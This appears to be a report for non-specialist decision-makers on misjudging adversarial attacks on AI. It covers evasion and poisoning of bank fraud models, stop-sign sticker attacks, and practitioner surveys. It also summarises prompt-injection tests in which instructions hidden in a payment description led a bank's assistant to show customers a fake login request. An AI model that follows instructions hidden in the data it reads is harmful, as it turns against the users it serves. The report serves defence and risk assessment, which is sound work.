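# What non-specialist decision-makers get wrong about adversarial attacks on AI

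## What adversarial attacks are, and who has to judge the risk

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave or leak information by exploiting how its model learns or processes input. By 2004, before the current wave of AI, researchers had shown that carefully altered junk email could get past a spam filter that had learned from examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. The executives, board members, officials and legislators who set the budgets and write the rules usually have no training in machine learning or security, and few will have read any of these papers.

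A retail bank's board might have a fixed sum to spend on security next year. It could spend some of it on protecting the machine-learning model that scores every payment for signs of fraud, and the rest on ordinary systems such as staff logins, customer accounts, email and servers. An adviser has told the board, correctly, that researchers can fool fraud models. The board has to decide how much this should change the way it divides the money.

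### What could happen to the bank's models

The adviser most likely means evasion, which is altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested evasion on anonymised payment records from a large banking group. Their simulated thief controls only the amount and timing of each transfer. The thief builds a separate fraud detector, runs each planned transfer through it, and sends only those that raise no alarm. The thief got between 54% and 100% of the transfers past the bank's detector without knowing anything about it, depending on the detector and the sums involved.

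Those figures are alarming, but they are misleading on their own. When the thief sent many transfers of €2,500, one common type of detector missed 63% of them but still raised an alarm for 93% of the victims. A system that the banking group actually used did far worse, raising an alarm for only 6%. The same attack could therefore be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on which detector the bank runs.

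Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Banks retrain fraud models on recent payments, and Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated an attack that exploits this retraining. If the model mistakes a fraudulent payment for an honest one, that payment is treated as honest in the next round of training, and the thief can then try a bigger fraud. With full knowledge of the system, the simulated thief took up to €1 million from thirty victims. When the thief had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected between 55% and 91% of the attacks, but the thief still took between about €42,000 and €388,000 on average.

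In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) doubt that even many fraudsters working together could inject enough payments to poison a model that learns from the whole bank's traffic, although they grant that frequent retraining gives the newest payments extra weight. The two positions are closer than they look, since the thief in the simulation only has to shift the model's judgement of thirty customers.

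Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, describes a case involving an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter left traces of its workings in the emails it handled. Researchers used these traces to build a copy, then used what they learned from the copy to get past the original. Raff and his co-authors doubt that stealing a model is worthwhile as an end in itself, because the thief could often build one with similar effort and a stolen copy is never better than the original.

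Model inversion also uses a model's outputs, but to recover information about the training data. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the method to a police artist's sketch. The attacker starts from a random guess and keeps making small changes that bring the model closer to recognising it. In Lohn's hypothetical bank example, someone might infer a customer's purchasing habits from the fraud model.

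Prompt injection, the newest of these attacks, targets language models rather than the fraud model. It is text that a language model reads as content but follows as an instruction, against the wishes of its operator or user. The security company Blue41 tested it on the AI assistant in a European bank's app. The testers only had to send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant read the description and produced a false request to log in again, inside the bank's own app. This was a controlled test, and the bank has since closed the gap. Blue41 sells monitoring for such assistants.

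### What the attacker has to know

How much of this a criminal could do depends on their access to the model. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its training data and inner workings. Black-box access means only being able to send the model inputs and see its answers. Researchers call anything in between grey-box access.

An attack can be very easy with white-box access. Lohn took a photograph of a Georgetown building that a standard image classifier had labelled a castle, with 85.8% confidence, and changed it so slightly that a person would struggle to notice. The classifier then labelled it a triceratops, with 99.9% confidence. The program was at most twenty lines long and ran in about a second. But Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, which a fraudster targeting a bank's model would not normally have. Vassilev and his co-authors explain that researchers grant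 the attacker this much knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. A 100% success rate under those conditions is therefore a stress-test result, and a board would be wrong to read it as a forecast.

Black-box attacks are harder against a bank's fraud detection model than against an online image classifier. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier, which is easy to manage when the classifier is an online service that answers queries all day. At a bank, each query is a payment on a stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues describe how this limits the attack. Stolen cards cost money, and the bank's automatic checks block a card that makes payments too quickly. The thief can neither see nor change some of the information the model uses, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular shop terminal. An accepted payment is weak evidence of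 success, because a human investigator may review it later and block the card. The bank also keeps retraining the model, so what the thief has learned becomes outdated. A thief with an unlimited supply of cards could get round most of these obstacles, but nobody has established how many cards would be enough in practice.

Even in the version of the evasion experiments that Carminati and colleagues call black-box, the thief already has a set of transactions from this bank or another one, a month of each victim's payment history, and the power to make payments in the victim's name. They think the set of transactions is the hardest to get, since banks rarely release such data. They assume the thief gets the rest through phishing or malware on the victim's phone or computer. The evasion attack therefore starts with an ordinary one. This matters for the board's decision because spending to stop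 criminals from stealing customers' logins also protects the fraud model from evasion, while spending to harden the model does nothing for a bank whose servers someone has broken into.

It is less clear how much safety the bank gains by keeping its model secret. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation by Richards and colleagues in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, while white-box attacks always succeeded. Carminati and colleagues found that extra knowledge hardly helped the thief until the thief knew everything. The results may differ partly because even the least informed thief in the Carminati study was well equipped. If an attacker can get similar data, keeping the model secret is less reassuring than it sounds.

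### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and ordinary attacks

A budget line called "AI threats" could cover several unrelated problems. An attack on AI targets an AI system. An AI-enabled attack uses AI as a tool against any target, so a scammer who uses a cloned voice to talk a bank clerk into releasing a payment has carried out an AI-enabled attack even if the bank owns no AI model. The preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas of work. The remedies also differ. The bank needs a rule that somebody calls back on a known number to guard against the cloned voice, and no improvement to a fraud-detection model will replace that rule.

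An ordinary attack is one that would work on any software, such as a stolen password, an exposed database or a phishing email, and AI products are just as vulnerable to it. Raff and his co-authors describe a facial-recognition company that misconfigured a web service and so left its training data and code open to anyone. That mistake could have given an attacker white-box access, which is otherwise hard to get.

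Some attacks combine an ordinary software flaw with an attack on the AI. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how testers examined the chatbot of their own business bank and found cross-site scripting, a familiar web flaw that lets an outsider's code run inside a customer's logged-in session. They then showed that a doctored invoice or payment reference could carry the code to the customer, with the help of some prompt injection. The bank at first judged that the flaw could hurt only the user who typed the code in. After the testers explained the problem, the bank fixed it within two days of their report by changing how the app displayed the chatbot's answers, a kind of repair familiar to web developers.

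### Risk exposure

To compare such different dangers the board needs a common unit. The usual one is risk exposure: the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. With invented figures for one year, the bank's comparison might look like this:

- Phishing of customer logins: 90% probability × €500,000 loss = €450,000
- Evasion of the fraud model by a skilled gang: 1% probability × €20,000,000 loss = €200,000

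Ordinary fraud creates more than twice the exposure of evasion, although a single success causes only one-fortieth of the loss. The first line is easier to estimate because ordinary fraud is common enough to count. The Dutch central bank, DNB (2026), cites official figures showing that around 10% of people in the Netherlands aged 15 or over were victims of online scams and fraud in 2025. The 1% in the second line is much less certain. At 2.25% the two exposures would be equal, and at 3% evasion would be the bigger problem. An adviser who puts the evasion risk at "one to three percent" therefore hasn't established which threat should take priority, and few advisers could honestly be more precise.

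Knowing the size of each exposure is also not enough to divide the budget. A large exposure may be expensive to reduce and a small one cheap, so the board should ask how much exposure each extra euro removes. Raff and his co-authors do this for evasion, with a break-even formula for buying a more robust model (one trained to resist evasion).

### When a board is wrong

In this report, "misconception" covers both errors of fact and errors of weighting. A bank director would be making an error of fact to believe that nobody can manipulate the bank's models without first breaking into its network. Lohn points out that neither evasion nor poisoning requires a break-in, and the two-cent transfer to the banking assistant did not require one either. In an error of weighting, the director has the facts roughly right but gives one danger far more or far less attention than the evidence supports.

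A bank can give evasion too little weight or too much, and Lunghi and colleagues describe the consequences of each. A bank that underrates evasion is vulnerable to the first fraudster who finds a method that works. Overrating it does harm every day, because robust models are usually less accurate, and a less accurate fraud model blocks more honest customers or misses more everyday fraud. Paladini and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Their defence stopped much of the simulated theft but raised the number of false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector.

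Two people can tolerate different levels of risk without either being mistaken. Suppose two directors accept both lines of the calculation above, but one still wants to spend more on evasion because a loss of €20 million would sink the bank, whereas it can absorb €500,000 every year. Vassilev and his co-authors decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because it depends too much on the context. A director's guess also shouldn't be called a misconception when there is too little evidence to test it. If nobody knows how many stolen cards a serious evasion attack would take, a guess may turn out wrong, but nobody can yet show that it is.

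### Whose beliefs the studies measured

A practitioner builds, runs or secures AI systems. In this report, a non-specialist is someone who sets the budget or the rules for those systems without being trained to build, run or secure them. Researchers have studied practitioners far more than non-specialists. In the interview studies, for example, most participants were engineers and security staff.

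Findings about engineers may not apply to their directors. Raff and colleagues, who write partly for managers, open by observing that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. Directors may well know even less. But a director who has never heard of evasion will not overrate it, while one who has sat through a vivid demonstration might, and we can't learn from interviews with engineers which kind of director is more common.

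The evidence on non-specialists themselves tends to be indirect. Surveys ask executives what worries them or what they plan to buy, and the reader has to infer what they believe. That inference can be wrong, because an executive may rank a threat high in response to a regulator or last week's headlines. The rest of the evidence comes from advisers. Lohn writes that machine-learning security receives too little attention in national security circles. He was well placed to notice, but this is one expert's impression of an audience he was trying to persuade.

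## Interviews with organisations that use machine learning

The first study of which adversarial attacks organisations feared came from Microsoft. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, ranging from Fortune 500 companies to non-profits and government bodies. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building the machine-learning models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. They did not interview executives, so the beliefs they attribute to an "organisation" are what an engineer or a security specialist told them.

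The interviews covered only organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, and no startups. Eighteen of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and government, where security is a daily concern. The other six included a publisher, a food processor and a translation service. Most operated in the United States or Europe. If this selection skewed the results, it probably made organisations look better prepared than they typically were.

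Even so, only five had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Three said they were securing their machine-learning systems at the time and 22 said they were not. The remaining three, all government bodies, gave no usable answer. (The paper's introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28, which works only if those three count as lacking them.)

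### The most feared attack

The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most.

| Attack | Organisations naming it |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (extraction) | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model (a hidden trigger makes an otherwise normal model misbehave) | 4 |
| Membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) | 3 |
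| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world (altering an object that a camera or sensor will read) | 0 |
| Reprogramming (making a model do a different task from the one it was built for) | 0 |
| Malicious provider (recovering a customer's training data while running its machine-learning service) | 0 |
| Attack on the machine-learning supply chain (tampering with models or data that the organisation gets from others) | 0 |
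| Exploiting software dependencies (using a flaw in software that the system relies on) | 0 |

The counts add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. The paper's table of industries also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice.

Interviewees were asked about the impact of attacks but not their probability. A large retailer named model stealing because it had a proprietary algorithm to lose, and a bank worried about information on its clients and employees. We can't tell from either answer how likely they thought the attack was, so the table doesn't rank attacks by risk exposure. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came top partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse.

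The table counts only each organisation's top concern, so one that worried a good deal about its suppliers, but slightly more about poisoning, would still have left the supply-chain row at zero. Still, 26 of the 28 organisations depended on somebody else's code or models, and none of them ranked an attack through that route first. Sixteen built their models with publicly available toolkits, ten bought machine learning as a service, and only two built their systems from scratch.

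The paper reports that organisations still emphasised traditional security. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial attacks looked "futuristic". Later researchers have taken this one analyst's description as the general view in 2020.

### Libraries and cloud providers

Engineers usually build models with free software libraries, such as Google's TensorFlow or Facebook's PyTorch, which supply general tools for training. Many security analysts in the Microsoft study expected these libraries to be secure against adversarial attacks already. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that analysts familiar with ordinary software assume companies like Google and Facebook have tested whatever they release.

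It is fair to assume that a library's maintainers will deal with ordinary flaws. If a bug lets an outsider run code, they can fix it, and the update protects everyone who installs it. But a model can be open to evasion even when the library works perfectly, because the weakness lies in what the model learned from its training data. Google, which maintains TensorFlow, has never seen a bank's payment records, so it can't test the fraud model that the bank trains on them. In 2020 TensorFlow was the only one of the main libraries that pointed users to tools for testing a model against evasion attacks.

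One respondent whose organisation bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". This belief is less clearly wrong than the one about libraries. A provider that supplies a finished model can train it to resist evasion and limit how many queries a stranger sends. But it can't know whether the customer's training data is trustworthy, and it doesn't decide who gets to use the customer's app. Providers and customers divide responsibility for security in ordinary cloud computing, and the mistake is to assume that the provider has taken on all of it.

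Mink, Kaur and colleagues (*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, 2023) interviewed 21 people who built machine-learning models or prepared the data for them. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. None of the 21 knew of a ready-made defence. Asked how they would protect a model, some said they would look for a suitable software package or see what Google Cloud offered, so they at least understood that a defence might not already be in place. Several wished that popular libraries and platforms included defences, which the analysts discussed above had taken for granted three years earlier.

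A newer version of the belief concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks largely by itself. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), developers of agents often leave security to the language model, by putting vague instructions in its prompt, or to end users who can't fully judge the risks. The paper proposes ready-made protection that developers can add without being experts, which is close to what Mink's interviewees wanted.

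Worry about suppliers has become easier to find. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) describes an industry summit on software supply chains where participants said it was hard to choose outside models they could trust. This contrasts with the zero votes in 2020, but people who attend a supply-chain summit are more likely than most to worry about suppliers.

### The assumed break-in

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, wanted to know how practitioners picture an attack in the first place. They interviewed 15 people at European organisations with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals had turned them down following internal risk assessments. Each participant described a machine-learning project, drew the steps from data to finished product, and discussed where somebody might attack it. The interviewers then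 brought up particular attacks, choosing ones that the Microsoft study had found relevant to industry. (They date the interviews to 2019, but also say that the pandemic forced them online, so 2020 or later is more likely.)

Five of the 15 did not mention adversarial attacks until the interviewers asked. Several of those who discussed them described a break-in instead. One said that only somebody who logged in to the company's computers could carry out membership inference. Another thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although a user could upload the poisoned data. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software package rather than a trigger hidden in a neural network.

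Mink and colleagues found the same assumption among people whose systems were open to attack. One participant worked for a contractor that let outsiders query its models over the internet. They found adversarial examples worrying but thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems, when anyone able to send queries could have tried. Another participant, who worked on predictions for a bank using sensitive financial data, felt protected because the security team would be the first line of defence. But keeping intruders out does not stop a client who is entitled to query the model from using its answers to extract information about the training data.

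These are errors of fact, whether or not anyone ever carries out such an attack. The contractor's employee had concluded that an exposed system was closed. Such misconceptions also formed easily. Mink and colleagues explained adversarial attacks, with examples, near the end of each interview, and some participants came away with the same wrong ideas about what an attacker needs. It took a detailed discussion to correct them.

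It is less clear whether practitioners are wrong in general to mix adversarial and ordinary attacks, and Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether the two need separate treatment. The participant who thought of a malicious software package described a real danger, though not the one the interviewers meant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces many practical failures of language models to familiar problems, such as programs with excessive privileges and software that fails to check its inputs. On this view, the new element is that a single piece of text can carry a user's request, untrusted evidence and an attacker's instructions at once. Somebody who treats a language model as one more untrusted component in an ordinary system will therefore get a lot right. Mixing the two kinds of attack does harm when it leads people to conclude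 that a strong password would have stopped an adversarial one.

### Nobody's job

The participants in the Bieringer study took it for granted that they faced ordinary security threats, and could name their defences, such as encryption and passwords. But four of the 15 said that adversarial attacks were somebody else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's. Seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability to carry one out. Nine believed that measures they already had would work as a defence, although some of these, such as having a person check the data, were there for other reasons.

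The participants in Mink and colleagues' study were even vaguer about who was responsible. Different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one reported a dedicated team for adversarial attacks. One participant, who worked on data for a defence intelligence agency, said "we see it all the time", but nearly half of the 21 had not known about adversarial attacks before the interview. Only one had ever put a defence in place.

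This is partly because of how companies divide up work. Many data scientists didn't know how other teams had gathered their data, and one described the security team as living in a different world. An attack can enter at one stage and do its damage at another. If someone poisons the data during collection, for example, the effect may appear only after a different team has put the model into use. Teams can miss such an attack even if each is competent at its own job.

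### Whether low concern was a mistake

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues reported low security awareness among machine-learning practitioners in a 2021 study, whose title quotes one who had never thought about securing their systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of participants at 83. The study's awareness score also covered privacy and ordinary security, so a participant with a low score may still have known about adversarial attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also describes practitioners' awareness as generally quite low, but it bases this on Boenisch and another earlier study, not on new data.

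Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners is better evidence of low concern than of low awareness. Before naming any attack, they asked what security challenge worried participants most. They counted 21 mentions of adversarial attacks, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of data, many of which were too vague to classify. About half the participants thought it unlikely that anyone would attack their AI systems in the next twelve months.

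Experience mostly supported them. Twenty-four participants said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an adversarial attack. Three of these attacks were evasion, but two involved self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. The other two were poisoning. In the more detailed case, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. That leaves about three credible attacks among 139 people. The true number could be higher, since practitioners may not notice an attack, and none of the people Mink interviewed monitored their models for one.

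Grosse and colleagues then described particular attacks and asked participants why each was or wasn't relevant to them. Many of those who dismissed an attack gave sensible reasons. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't access the training data. One participant used only data from the company's own clinical studies. Others didn't let outsiders query their models, or replaced the models so often that a stolen copy would be useless. A few answers were confused. Five people dismissed evasion with arguments about their training data, which evasion doesn't alter.

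Concern about attacks could be just as uninformed. The researchers included a made-up attack in which training data deletes a model that has not yet been trained. Participants as a group rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some expressed high concern about it. The survey also covered only the top attacks in the Microsoft ranking, so it could not show whether practitioners had started to worry about the supply chain.

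Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran a second survey for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see or change in their systems, then compared the answers with published attacks to check whether attackers could realistically do what academic papers assume.

- About a third let outsiders send queries to the model and see its answers, while a quarter gave outsiders no access to data, queries, answers or the model itself.
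- White-box evasion was possible for outsiders in 4.1% of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6%.
- The black-box evasion papers mostly needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners set their limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries at all (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.6%) or an unlimited number (15.5%).
- Only 6.6% said that their training data was publicly accessible, but some of those who kept it closed had collected much of it from public sources, where an attacker could have planted something beforehand.

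Low concern about evasion by a stranger was reasonable for the quarter of respondents who gave outsiders no access to their models, but it is harder to defend for those who allowed unlimited queries, unless an attacker would gain nothing by fooling the model. An average level of concern across the industry can't be right for both groups. The survey relies on what practitioners knew about their own systems, so it will have missed any outside access they had overlooked. Nearly half built on third-party models and 88.8% used open-source code, so an attacker could sometimes compromise a system through a supplier without any direct access to it.

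Practitioners' knowledge of AI security had no measurable link with how open their systems were. In the 2022 survey, people who knew about adversarial attacks had been more concerned about them and reported more protective measures. Grosse and colleagues suggest that openness may depend on things they didn't measure, such as the business model. A company that sells a model's answers has to let customers send the model questions, even if its engineers understand the danger well.

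The security analyst of 2020 was probably right to put phishing first. Calling adversarial attacks "futuristic" was an exaggeration even then, since Siva Kumar and colleagues could already point to attacks of some kind on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla. But few organisations had evidence of an attack on their own models, and the 22 of 28 that declined to assign staff may have been using limited people sensibly. The same reasoning doesn't excuse the beliefs about libraries and break-ins. One organisation might put phishing first because it has checked that outsiders can't access its models, and another because it wrongly thinks TensorFlow protects them. Their budgets would look the same, but if each then put a model online, only the first would see a reason to change its budget.

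### Practitioners in 2025 and 2026

More recent interviews suggest that security staff now take these attacks more seriously. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026) interviewed 25 people about using language models in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intruders. The researchers presented five risks and deliberately left out attack techniques such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but many participants brought them up anyway. One said that no reliable defence against prompt injection existed yet. Another considered the risk high for language models open to the public and lower for private ones, which fits what the Grosse surveys found about access.

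The comparison with 2020 is fairly close, because the "futuristic" remark also came from a security analyst. But Thurner and colleagues only accepted people who had used language models themselves. People with a security background may also be quicker to worry than people who build models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found this in a survey of only 12 professionals. Some gaps in understanding remained despite the new attitude. One engineer who used language models daily admitted to not really knowing what they do in the background.

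All but one of the 25 interviewees distrusted the companies that supply language models. They worried that a supplier might leak confidential data, whereas the 2020 respondent had trusted the supplier to make its models resist attack, so this isn't a straightforward reversal of the earlier belief. Distrust hadn't changed what people bought. Almost all thought they could easily prevent leaks by running a model on their own computers, yet 19 reported using commercial cloud services. One engineer still said that bias in a model was the responsibility of the company providing it.

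Banks seem to know about adversarial attacks but do little to guard against them. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) draws on six interviews and 14 survey replies, mostly from security managers and specialists at banks and consultancies. Thirteen of the 14 respondents knew about attacks such as evasion and poisoning, and four or five had encountered one directly (the paper gives 28.6% in one place and 35.7% in another). Yet the researchers found that institutions did very little to test their AI models against attack or to monitor them once in use. Karaosman and colleagues point out that people interested in AI were more likely to answer the survey, so these figures are weak evidence of how common attacks on banks are.

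### What staff said about their managers

Some participants in these studies were leaders, though few were clearly non-specialists. Eight of Bieringer's 15 participants were managers, but at small companies, and nearly everyone in that sample had studied machine learning. Four of Thurner's 25 were chief information security officers, who are leaders but also specialists. Karaosman's survey included one financial officer, whose answers the researchers don't report separately.

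Grosse and colleagues compared technical with non-technical participants in their 2022 survey and found no difference in concern. This is weak evidence about non-specialists, because many people in the non-technical group must have been researchers or data scientists. The group contained 91 of the 139 participants, but the whole sample included only 17 auditors, product owners and domain experts, plus about 25 people who described their role in their own words.

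The remaining evidence comes from staff describing the people above them. Some of Mink's participants said that clients or managers decided what a project had to include, and that these people probably didn't know or care about adversarial attacks. One said that short deadlines left no time or energy to develop defences. The participant from defence intelligence estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Another described a bank that would not give up any accuracy because doing so would lose it money. In Grosse's 2022 survey, one participant named "convincing stakeholders of the risks" as a challenge.

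When an employee can't convince a manager, the manager may not understand the threat, or may understand it and have better uses for the money. The bank in Mink's example might have compared the cost of lower accuracy with the expected loss from an attack, or might never have considered the attack, and the employee's account fits both possibilities. A consultant told Karaosman and colleagues that managers like to mention AI in strategy discussions while their analysts keep using the same dashboards and rules. This is first-hand evidence of what managers talk about, but much weaker evidence of what they think an attacker could do.

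Any claim about which of these beliefs directors share is therefore an inference. Directors seem unlikely to share the belief about software libraries, since many may not know what a library such as TensorFlow is. They are more likely to assume a break-in. Mink's participants said that their companies' general security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing but never mentioned adversarial attacks, and a director who takes the same course will learn to think of attackers as intruders. The belief about providers may be the easiest for directors to hold, because a director who approves a contract for an AI service can reasonably suppose that the price includes its security. To find out, researchers would have to ask directors which attacks they think the contract covers and compare their answers with its terms.

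## Altered stop signs and crude phishing pages

Directors with no background in machine learning may still have seen the photograph of a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. It comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in which the stickers caused a model to read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Press coverage and briefings for policymakers have spread the picture far beyond computer science. The recorded attempts by criminals to get past a model are much more mundane, and include many fake login pages with blurred logos. Directors who associate "adversarial attack" with the stop sign may prepare for the wrong attacks.

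### How the stickers worked

Eykholt and colleagues wanted to know whether evasion would work outside a computer. Many earlier attacks changed the pixels of a digital image, often too slightly for a camera to pick up. Stickers on a real sign have to work from many distances and angles, and a printer has to be able to produce their colours.

The researchers built two models that recognise road signs. One had learned 17 common American signs and named 91% of its test images correctly. The other had learned German signs, with American stop signs swapped in, and scored 95.7%. Having built the models, the researchers had white-box access and could compute the gradient, a set of numbers showing how much a small change to each pixel would shift the model's answer. They used it to find the parts of the sign where changes had the most effect. They then restricted the changes to patches in those places,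 shaped to look like graffiti or abstract art, and had a program search for the pattern that gave the lowest total of three quantities:

- the size of the change
- a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce
- the model's average distance from the answer the attackers wanted, over many images of the sign from different positions

The attackers printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on a real stop sign. For the first test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the second, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and gave the model every tenth frame of the video. The table shows how often each model classified the abstract-art version as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

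| Test | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from fixed positions | 100% | 80% |
| Video from a moving car | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Images cropped less carefully | 70% | 60% |

For the first two rows, the researchers cropped every image around the sign by hand before giving it to the model. The last row shows the results with a partly random crop instead. The models still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time.

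The car in the experiment was only carrying a phone. A car that reads signs itself must first find the sign in a busy scene, using a different kind of model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) responded to the sticker work with the finding in its title. But Eykholt's team soon reported that an improved version of the method could fool a widely used detector. They left open whether the stickers would work against a model they couldn't inspect.

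### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether somebody who wanted self-driving cars to crash at a junction would bother making subtle alterations to a stop sign. They could put a bag over the sign or knock it down instead. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every model. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some over and others were never put up where they should have been. They also have to plan for false signs, because people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a carmaker should want a model that resists tiny alterations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

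An attacker may still have reasons to prefer stickers. Somebody will report a fallen sign and put it back up, but people may ignore what looks like graffiti for months. Stickers could also harm only the cars that rely on a camera, while a missing sign endangers everybody at the junction. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtle attack may last longer and be easier to deny. But they looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found none. The real attackers they describe, such as spammers and people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally, make large and obvious changes because nothing stops them.

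### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's system in real driving conditions, even though the attackers had no access to its inner workings. This showed that such attacks can work on commercial cars, but not how many other cars had the same weakness.

The broadest test is by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four recent car models, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States, past altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They tried three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because they couldn't see inside the cars' systems, they designed the stickers against two publicly available models and hoped they would also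 work on the cars. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

The team tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, running each one three times. Twenty-eight failed every time, and two succeeded every time. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one used Eykholt's method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks carried over from one model to another.

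The 6.67% average is a little too reassuring. Only two of the four cars recognised stop signs, and one of those two could be fooled reliably. The attacks failed in all 18 combinations with speed-limit signs. Knowing which car was vulnerable would help a fleet buyer more than the average does, but Wang and colleagues agreed not to name it.

The researchers suggest that the low success rate may be partly due to the cars' memory. Three of the four cars remembered any sign they had seen for a second until they had driven past it, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign only has to fool the car once. But memory can't explain the stop-sign results, because the car that failed had it and the other car that recognised stop signs resisted all six attacks without it.

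A few stickers can fool some cars on sale today, but not every car. These were all tests by researchers, and they don't show how often anyone will try it on a public road.

### Vividness and dread

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. In one experiment, participants heard lists containing 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who had to say which sex was more numerous, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a danger could likewise seem more likely if it is easy to imagine.

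The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised related research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). When members of the public rated hazards on many qualities, two groups stood out. These were dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The public's sense of risk mostly followed dread, while experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, and experts ranked it twentieth.

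The altered stop sign scores high on all of this. It is easy to picture, the passengers can do nothing about it, and they would not notice the cause. By contrast, a phishing page is familiar to anyone with an email account. If the psychology carries over to attacks on AI, directors and officials will tend to overestimate how often attacks like the one with the stickers happen.

Availability would raise the director's estimate of the probability used to calculate risk exposure. But dread can make a director want protection from a kind of loss even when that estimate is accurate. Slovic did not regard the public's ratings as simply mistaken, since people may reasonably care about things a death count leaves out, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe.

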